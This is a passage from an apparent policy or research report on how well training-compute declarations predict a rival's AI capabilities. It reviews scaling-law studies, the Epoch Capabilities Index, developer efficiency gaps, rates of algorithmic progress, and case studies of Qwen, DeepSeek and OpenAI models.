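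On 66 tasks, the network's forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve from loss to score, even though the researchers gave the curve an advantage by supplying the model's true loss at each later point in training. The network also produced ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and they contained it 77.6% of the time. Few of the other forecasting methods have error bars that have been checked this way.

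The researchers fitted both methods to models with up to 1 billion parameters from one collection. When they applied the S-shaped curve to models from other families, some much larger and one with a different architecture, its error was about four times as large as on new runs from the original collection. An analyst who applied a curve fitted to domestic models to a rival's model would not even know that model's true loss.

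### What the developer has and a rival state lacks

A good forecast may require many small models, and a developer can train as many as it needs with its own recipe. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, varying settings such as the learning rate. They could not fit a reliable scaling law for loss with 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256. A government could easily afford runs this small, but it would have to guess the rival's recipe.

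The developer also knows its model's loss and how loss relates to ability for models trained on its data. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have about equal abilities when their losses are equal, even if their sizes and architectures differ. This relation breaks when the training data differ, so if a rival declared its loss along with its compute, an analyst would still need models trained on similar data to convert the loss into a score.

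Checkpoints give the developer early scores from the large run and a way to average out noise. The developer also knows what steps it took late in training, which can change scores but use so little compute that a declaration would show almost no trace of them. When Meta ended the pre-training of its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with practice material for GSM8K, the model's score on that benchmark improved by 24%. The same treatment made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model.

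Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, give an idea of how much a shared recipe matters. They fitted formulas to versions of two Llama 2 models, using training compute and prompt length to predict scores on arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation. They then forecast scores for five other models. For Llama 2 70B, from the same family but trained with about five times as much compute, every error was about 3 points or less.

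For four models from other developers, most prediction errors were below 7 points, but Google's Gemma 2 2B scored 26 points higher on common-sense reasoning than predicted from its compute.

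## Statistical comparisons across many developers' released models

A government that does not know a rival's training recipe can still study models released by many developers, using public test scores and compute estimates. The errors of forecasts based on these models indicate roughly how wrong an estimate for an unfamiliar developer could be. These errors depend heavily on which models the analyst compares, because compute explains much of the difference between very small and very large models but little of the difference among recent large models.

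### Early forecasts from compute

David Owen tested such forecasts in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). He collected results for models of 36 sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The benchmarks were BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of language tasks, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens. He then converted that loss into the compute a developer would need to reach it with the best split between parameters and tokens. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the weaker models' scores and checked how well it predicted the stronger models' scores.

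Across one order of magnitude of compute, forecasts of a benchmark's overall score were off by an average of 6 percentage points, and the error grew over larger ranges. Single tasks were less predictable. The error was below 10% for more than half of the tasks but much larger for some, particularly multiple-choice tasks. A government worried about one ability, such as finding software flaws, would face the larger single-task errors.

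Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, examined scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing, but above that level scores rose by about 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter. On both tests, newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones trained with the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models would underestimate a new model's score.

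### Separating capability from efficiency

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed a way to fit one scaling law to different developers' models. They assumed that all models share a few underlying abilities and that developers differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

The team gathered scores on eight benchmarks for 77 pre-trained models from 21 families, such as Meta's Llama 2, and used principal component analysis to find the combinations of scores that varied most from model to model. One combination, roughly a weighted average of all eight scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasized reasoning and a third that emphasized programming brought the total to about 97%.

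Ruan and colleagues related each of these abilities to compute with a straight line:

S = θ × log(C) + ν

S is the model's level of the ability and C is its training compute. The constants θ and ν differ between families, and the lines fit closely within most of them.

These lines show how much efficiency varied. On the general ability, a model in Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family trained with 10^23 FLOP would match a Llama 2 model trained with about 2.6 × 10^23. A model in the multilingual BLOOM family trained with the same compute would match a Llama 2 model trained with only about 3.3 × 10^22, a little below the range of real Llama 2 models. For the same declared compute, the Llama 2-equivalent compute was therefore about eight times as high for Qwen1.5 as for BLOOM.

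The team also compared two ways of using weaker models to predict stronger models' scores on four tasks that other researchers had called emergent. Predictions based on training compute had a typical (root-mean-square) error that ranged from 11 points on unscrambling words to 35 points on two-digit multiplication. Predictions based on the models' abilities, as measured by other benchmarks, had errors of between 6 and 11 points. The researchers recorded their formulas in May 2024 and found that the predictions also held for models released over the next few months, including Llama 3.1 405B.

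The more accurate method requires the model's own test scores, so a government couldn't use it on a model that a rival keeps private. The method could still be applied to a released model whose compute is secret. Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks, along with the results of weaker models, to predict its performance on two sets of agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps towards a goal.

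### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The principal component analysis needed nearly every model's score on every benchmark. Over longer periods such data don't exist, because developers stop using old tests once they become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem by estimating models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the formula behind it:

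score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, not its compute, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set D = 0 and α = 1 for WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. They estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60, which gives this predicted score on WinoGrande:

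σ(1 × (1.60 − 0)) = 1/(1 + e^−1.60) = 0.83, or 83%

GPT-5, at 2.65, would score 93%. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, GPT-4 would score 31% and GPT-5 79%, so the harder test would separate the two models much better.

The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It left out any model with fewer than four scores. The formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Both figures are for scores used in the fit.

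Epoch AI publishes the index on a more convenient scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's time horizon. The research group METR uses time horizon to measure how long a task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person.

A single number summarizes a model's capabilities fairly well because models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on others. In a comparison of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. (A correlation of 1 would mean two benchmarks ranked the models identically.) But individual benchmarks' correlations with the index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96.

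Some exceptions arise because developers specialize. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A rival that concentrated on one military use could therefore have a model much stronger in that field than its overall index suggests. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

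### How much of the difference compute explains

The index is calculated without compute data, so an analyst can test how closely it is related to compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is a larger study of a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which is a harder version of MMLU. It analyzed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models.

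The researchers divided the differences in models' scores among training compute, release period, developer, and everything else about the individual model. Compute explained 32% of the differences, the developer 14%, and the release period less than 10%, while 47% remained unexplained. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rose to 45%.

Across all the models, ten times more compute would raise a typical score from 50% to about 69%. Among the major developers' models, the same increase would raise a score from 50% to 75% in the half trained with less compute, but only to 61% in the half trained with more.

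On average, Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were too imprecise to show whether those companies had any advantage over small developers.

Knowing the developer still left a lot of uncertainty. After allowing for compute, developer and period, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. If that spread is symmetrical, an analyst who predicted a score of 50% should expect the true score to lie between about 35% and 65% four times out of five. On MATH Level 5, the efficiency gap was 186 times.

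Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which seems to conflict with these results. They got that figure by breaking down the scores of the best models at the start and end of the period, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. In their data, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, so even a large difference in efficiency would matter relatively little. A government would more likely compare a rival's model with a domestic one that used perhaps two or five times as much compute. With a gap that small, efficiency could easily matter more than compute.

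### Models trained with about the same compute

Epoch AI has published ECI scores and compute estimates for models released up to early 2026. The table shows five of these models, each trained with roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 119.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 130.6 |
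| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 139.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |

Claude 2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are 27 points apart, more than the 24 points between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. Much of the 27-point gap reflects two years of better methods. But Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3, which came out in the same month, still differ by 9 points, and Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two don't overlap.

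Far more compute didn't guarantee a higher score either. GPT-4.5 used about 90 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2 but scores only 137.7. Unlike DeepSeek-V3.2, it does not reason at length before answering.

A straight line fitted to 63 models with both a compute figure and an ECI score accounts for 61% of the variation in ECI. The index rises by about 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, but models typically lie about 10 points above or below the line. By the rough conversion to time horizons, a 10-point error means overestimating or underestimating the length of task a model can handle by a factor of four.

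Even the 61% figure overstates how well compute predicts capability, because the 63 models span more than four orders of magnitude of compute, from Microsoft's Phi-2 to Grok 4. Among the 40 models trained with at least 10^24 FLOP, which are closer to those a government would worry about, compute accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

Release date is a much better guide. For the same 40 models, it accounts for about 75% of the variation on its own and about 80% with compute, and the typical error falls to about 4 points. An analyst should therefore compare a rival's model with others of about the same age.

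The error would probably be larger for a model that was not used in the fit. Predictions based on release dates can also be wrong when methods change suddenly. Ho and colleagues found that extending the frontier trend from September 2024, just before reasoning models spread, would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. A release date is informative partly because developers learn from one another, so it may be less useful for assessing a rival that has developed its own methods in secret.

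### Gaps and biases in the data

Compute figures are missing for many of the most capable models. GPT-5 scores highest of the 63 models in the set, at 150. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 159, but Epoch AI lists no compute for it. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as "confident" for only two of the set's 14 models above 10^25 FLOP, Grok-2 and Llama 3.1 405B.

Sources can also disagree widely about a model's training compute. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's estimate. Their figure for DeepSeek-V3, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, is nearly 20 times Epoch AI's. It matches the result of applying the 6 × P × D rule to all 671 billion of the model's parameters, although only 37 billion are active on each token. If they used the total, they have probably underestimated DeepSeek's efficiency. They found similar overall patterns when they repeated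 their analysis without 16 closed models whose size and training data outsiders had estimated, but that check would not correct any resulting error for DeepSeek.

Errors like these make compute look like a worse predictor than it is, so an accurate declaration could predict capabilities better than the public data suggest. The improvement might be modest, though. If the compute estimates behind the 63-model line were typically off by a factor of three, those errors would add about 6 points of scatter. Removing that scatter would reduce the typical error from 10 points to about 8, because the squares of independent errors add.

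Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by estimating capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers report and from benchmarks that they don't. The reported benchmarks gave estimates higher by the equivalent of about 3 ECI points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI nevertheless warns of some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune to benchmarks more aggressively. Most of the recent models with compute figures are open-weight, so the fitted line may overstate how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute really is.

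Contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data, has a similar effect because a model can score well by remembering answers. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for it. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. The compute figures don't include the compute used to produce that text, which may explain some of Microsoft's apparent sixtyfold advantage.

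Finally, developers choose which models to release, and researchers choose which of those to test. Failed training runs rarely appear in the data, which makes the average return on compute look better than it is. Epoch AI also prioritizes testing frontier models, so its coverage of small ones is patchier. If small models attract attention mainly when they are unusually good, the fitted line will be too flat. A rival's unreleased model could be a disappointing run or one its developer considers too valuable to share, and released models provide little evidence about either.

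## Fitting a curve to one rival's own released models

A line fitted to many developers' models typically misses by about 10 ECI points, partly because the developers use different recipes. A government could try to remove that part of the error by fitting the line to the rival's models alone. This works if the rival trains its next model in much the same way as its last ones. But developers change their recipes often, and a line fitted to each developer's earlier models would have underestimated several recent models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI by 9 to 21 points.

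### From released models to a forecast

The analyst starts with the rival's released models whose training compute is known or can be calculated from published parameter and token counts. The analyst then measures each model's capability on a common scale and plots it against the logarithm of compute. A straight line fitted to the points and extended to the newly declared compute gives the forecast.

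A government can test a rival's models itself. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 with other models on a single capability scale fitted to 16 benchmarks and 35 models. V4 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in DeepSeek's own tests but did less well in CAISI's. A curve fitted to a rival's self-reported scores could be too high.

For models that share a recipe, Ho and colleagues use this equation:

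C = k × ln(F) + b

C is capability on their original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. F is training compute in FLOP, and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k determines how much capability rises with compute, and b reflects the efficiency of the training recipe.

The estimates of k cover three families of Meta models, with four models in each. At a slope of 0.18, ten times as much compute adds 0.18 × ln(10) = 0.41 units, where one unit is roughly 24 points on the published ECI scale. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units, so closing it with compute alone would take e^(1.05/0.18), or about 340, times as much compute.

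| Family | Slope k | Gain from ten times more compute | Compute needed to close the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 units (10 ECI points) | 340 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 units (11 ECI points) | 190 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 units (7 ECI points) | 6,300 times |

Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 has such a low slope, and they trust that estimate less than the other two. An analyst would forecast a gain of 13 ECI points from a hundredfold increase in compute using a slope of 0.12, or 22 points using 0.20. All three families come from one company, so another developer's slope could lie outside this range.

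### A held-out test on Qwen

Alibaba has published enough about its Qwen models to test the method. The table combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with its ECI scores as calculated in September 2026. Epoch AI rates the first four compute figures as "confident" and the fifth as "likely".

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | September 2023 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 106.3 |
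| Qwen-14B | September 2023 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 112.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 125.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 129.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (held out) | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 139.6 |

A line fitted to the first four models rises by 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and none of the four lies more than a point from it. For Qwen3, the line predicts 127.2, with a 90% prediction interval from 123.6 to 130.7. Qwen3 scored 139.6, about 12 points above the forecast and 9 above the top of the interval. If the earlier trend had held, Alibaba would have needed about 11 times as much compute to reach that score.

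Qwen3 came out only seven months after Qwen2.5-72B, but it was built differently. It is a sparse model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters on each token, and it can reason at length before answering. The four older models are dense and don't reason this way. The prediction interval is based on the assumption that a new model will scatter around the line as the old ones did, so it doesn't account for changes in how models are built.

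The interval is also too narrow because it ignores uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's 90% range for Qwen-7B is 96 to 112. With scores that uncertain, the four points lie so close to a line partly by luck.

Adding Qwen3 to the fit makes the interval far wider. The five-model line predicts 138.5 for Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, with a 90% interval from 121 to 156. The model's score of 143.8 falls inside, but the interval is 36 points wide, and the whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is only 24. (Epoch AI's compute figure for Qwen3-Max, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, is speculative.)

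### How few points there are

A line can always be fitted perfectly to two models, so two models give no information about its error. With three models, a 90% interval extends at least 6.3 times the typical scatter around the line on each side of the forecast. The multiplier falls to 2.9 with four models and 1.9 with ten. Few developers have published compute figures for ten comparable models.

DeepSeek has released three main generations with enough detail to calculate compute. Its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, which implies about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. A line fitted to ECI against the logarithm of compute for DeepSeek-V2 (1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, ECI 124.6) and DeepSeek-V3 (3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, ECI 133.1) predicts 140.4 for V4-Pro, 8.8 points below its actual score of 149.2.

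The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A line fitted to V2, V3 and V4-Pro predicts a score of 133 for V4-Flash, but the version DeepSeek released in July 2026 scored 154.4. The 90% interval contains that score only because it is so wide, running from 104 (about the level of Llama 2 34B) to 161 (about the level of GPT-5.5 Pro).

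The many updates that DeepSeek released between V3 and V4 wouldn't help an analyst much in estimating the slope, because they all used about the same compute. But they do show how much the recipe improved. For example, V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, scored 12 points higher than the original V3 with about 12% more compute.

### Starting from the newest model

An analyst can allow for past recipe changes by keeping the slope k fixed and updating b so that the line passes through the rival's newest tested model.

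This would have worked well for V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V3.2 used 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 146.5. Adding 12 points per tenfold increase in compute gives a forecast of 150.8 for V4-Pro, which is less than 2 points too high, even though DeepSeek had changed the architecture, the optimizer and the post-training.

Three months later the same approach would have failed. Starting from V4-Pro, it predicts 142 for V4-Flash, 12 points below the July version's score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that this version had the same architecture as April's V4-Flash but scored 10 points higher on its own index. That put it 6 points ahead of the much larger V4-Pro. DeepSeek had improved the model through new fine-tuning, the details of which *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* lists as undisclosed. A declaration of pre-training compute would have been the same for both versions.

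Pre-training recipes can also change quickly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's pre-trained version is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. It trained on 45 trillion tokens and uses 16 billion parameters when writing an answer but 8 billion when reading a prompt, so the compute rule gives either 4.3 × 10^24 or 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The higher figure is probably closer, because a model predicts each token in pre-training, as it does when writing. Even at that figure, DeepSeek matched V4-Pro's pre-trained model about five months later with less than half the compute.

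### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Applied to OpenAI's models, the method succeeds once and then fails badly. The table starts from GPT-4 and applies a slope of 0.18 to Epoch AI's compute estimates.

| Model | Release | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Capability predicted from GPT-4 | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | – | 1.60 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.12 | 2.09 |
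| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 2.65 |

The forecast for GPT-4.5 is almost exact. The blogger tmychow reached a similar result with a different method in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, fitting a trend to eight Llama 3 models and applying it to the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 did as well as the trend predicted, or slightly better.

This success depends on an uncertain compute figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The total at the high end of both ranges is almost five times the total at the low end. Another Epoch AI list gives a low-precision estimate of only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make the forecast 1.80, well below the measured 2.09. The larger estimate fits better with what OpenAI has said about the project. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes the company's chief system architect,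 Amin Tootoonchian, saying the team was "aiming for another 10x jump".

GPT-5 exceeded its forecast by 0.84 units, or about 20 ECI points. A model on GPT-4's line would have needed about 110 times as much compute as GPT-5 used to match GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern of growth. With that much compute, a model on GPT-4's line would have reached only about 2.3.

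Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new methods for training reasoning models, which made post-training much more productive in 2024. Post-training had used little compute until then. Epoch AI estimates that with these methods a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a developer spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training spending to $20 million without spending more on post-training.

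Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 or another model of that size. Post-training takes a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality training data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been outperforming OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI took a smaller model and scaled up its post-training as far as it could in the time available.

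The lower figure covers only GPT-5's final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5, counting experiments, because the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A foreign government with only the declared figures for final runs would have seen a drop of more than 80% and might have taken it as a sign that OpenAI was falling behind.

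### Distilled and missing models

Distillation can distort the fitted line even when the recipe for the largest models stays the same. Suppose that, without distillation, a developer's models would score 100 at 10^23 FLOP and 112 at 10^24. A line through those scores predicts 124 at 10^25. If the developer distils the smaller model from a stronger one and raises its score to 106, the slope halves and the forecast drops to 118.

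Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data for this reason. An analyst can do the same only if the developer discloses which models it distilled. Distillation can affect the final models too. DeepSeek built V4 by training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilling them into one. The compute figures above do not include that work.

The line also depends on which models the rival chooses to release. In Epoch AI's data, a line through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 rises 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. A line through GPT-4 and GPT-5 rises 48 points, and one through GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 falls 16, which would mean that more compute makes a model worse. If OpenAI had never released GPT-4.5, an outsider fitting a line to the other two models would have greatly overestimated what a larger training run could achieve.

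Developers may also release a model without disclosing its training compute, so it can't be included in the fit. In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave its ECI score, 166, but no compute figure. An analyst could compare it with other models but could not include it in the curve fitted to OpenAI's models.

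## Historical studies of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

An analyst whose curve from compute to capability stopped at DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have underestimated V4.1-Flash five months later. Every such curve becomes outdated because developers keep finding better methods and data. An analyst who knew how quickly this happens could correct for it.

Researchers express the rate of decline as a yearly factor. At a factor of 3, reaching the same ability takes a third as much compute as it did a year earlier. Published estimates for language models range from less than 2 to about 60, partly because the studies measure different things.

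### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that a developer has already reached. If one developer reaches a test score with 10^25 FLOP and another matches it a year later with 10^24, catch-up progress over that year is tenfold. Researchers can measure it from release dates, test scores and compute estimates.

Frontier progress is the extra capability that better methods give to the largest training runs, beyond what any model has yet reached. To measure it exactly, researchers would have to train a model using, for example, 2018 methods and today's compute, which nobody has done. Instead, they train small models with old and new methods and extrapolate.

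Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is possible, may have read how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs (distillation). But Epoch AI points out that if no developer has used more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets others match the best models with less compute but doesn't let anyone surpass them with 10^25 FLOP.

Mertens and colleagues also found that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier. In their data, methods shared by all developers made training 7.5 times as efficient between October 2022 and March 2025, or a little over twice as efficient each year. Some other gains stayed with the developers that made them, which suggests that methods spread more slowly than many people assume.

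A government that believes its rival is behind should therefore correct its curve with a catch-up rate. If the rival might be ahead, the frontier rate matters more, but researchers know much less about it.

### The record from 2012 to 2023

In an early estimate from 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that matching AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had originally. Epoch AI's *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress* notes that rates estimated this way can vary about tenfold with the choice of test and target score. Better methods seem to matter little if early models can reach the target with a bit more compute, but they seem to explain nearly all the progress if those models might need almost unlimited compute to reach it.

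Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a single target. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, spanning more than eight orders of magnitude of compute. The measure was how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an old standard collection. They then took the Chinchilla formula and replaced the parameter count N and token count D with "effective" values that grow over time:

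N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates at which developers learned to get more out of each parameter and each token. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

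The study's central estimate is that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to dividing the compute by about 2.7 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year, citing a 2024 study. Epoch AI's later review of the evidence gives a much wider interval with updated data, from a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

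Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their formula, and the one they chose accounted for about 91% of the variation in results not used to fit it. This good fit doesn't show that the formula correctly separates the contributions of compute and methods, because both improved together throughout the period. The study also covers only pre-training, so it misses gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

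Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more serious problem. The formula gives every developer in a given year the same efficiency, but developers with better methods may choose different amounts of data. Suppose Anthropic can beat xAI with a modest dataset and therefore doesn't collect a larger one. Because the smaller dataset goes with the better result, the fit will underestimate the value of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the best developers also have the most data, the fit will overestimate the value of data and attribute too little of the improvement to time.

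The error could be large. The constant β, which sets how quickly loss falls with more data, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the method stays fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 study. The estimated rate of progress in using data is inversely proportional to β, so Whitfill calculates, as a first pass, that the study overstates that rate by a factor of about nine. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 1.1 a year instead of 2.7.

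Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its data. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the usual method returned 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether efficient developers used more data or less.

### Estimates for newer models

The research behind the Epoch Capabilities Index covers more recent models and includes some gains from post-training. Ho and colleagues related capability (C) to compute (F) with the equation C = k × ln(F) + b, and set k to 0.168, the average slope of the three Meta model families. Among the most capable models of each period, the efficiency term b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

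The team also tried other methods on much the same data.

| Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from three Meta families, tracking the most capable models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Same slope, tracking the most efficient models | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| Slope from all models with compute figures, tracking the most capable | 2.7 times | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
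| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10 times (median) | 2 to 400 |

The estimate of 2.7 is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a slope fitted to all models overstates the effect of compute by including some of the gain from methods. The direct comparisons don't use this slope, but each relies on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a yearly fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

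In 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated catch-up, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability, by comparing models directly. He measured capability with Artificial Analysis's index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. For each of 12 score levels, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median across the levels was a 16-fold fall per year. A weighted average that favored the levels he trusted most gave a 57-fold fall, which he rounded to 60.

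As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth as much training compute and scored higher. The newer model generated about seven times as many tokens in the tests, because it reasons at length before answering, but it uses far fewer parameters on each token.

One critic objected that the high figures came from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, since almost any later model would look efficient next to them. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The critic then withdrew the claim.

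The critic still considered the method unreliable, because individual levels gave rates from 2 to 30,000 times a year. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but replied that most levels gave rates well above the 3 times a year he had previously believed. He also accepted that developers may have tuned newer models to the tests and that some test questions may have leaked into training data, both of which would make catch-up look too fast. His overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. The critic agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up.

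Anson Ho reviewed these and other estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess, which includes post-training, is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He calls Whitfill's critique potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own 2024 study. He still thinks progress is fast because several different methods, along with individual cases, suggest it.

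One of those cases is gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It used about the same training compute as GPT-3, released in 2020, but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Ho used OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models to relate compute to MMLU scores, and inferred that efficiency improved by 2 to 5 times a year, which compounds to 32 to 3,125 times over five years. Unlike most such comparisons, this one holds compute nearly constant, but it covers only one pair of models and one fairly easy test. OpenAI may also have distilled gpt-oss-20b from a stronger model.

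### Gains that grow with scale

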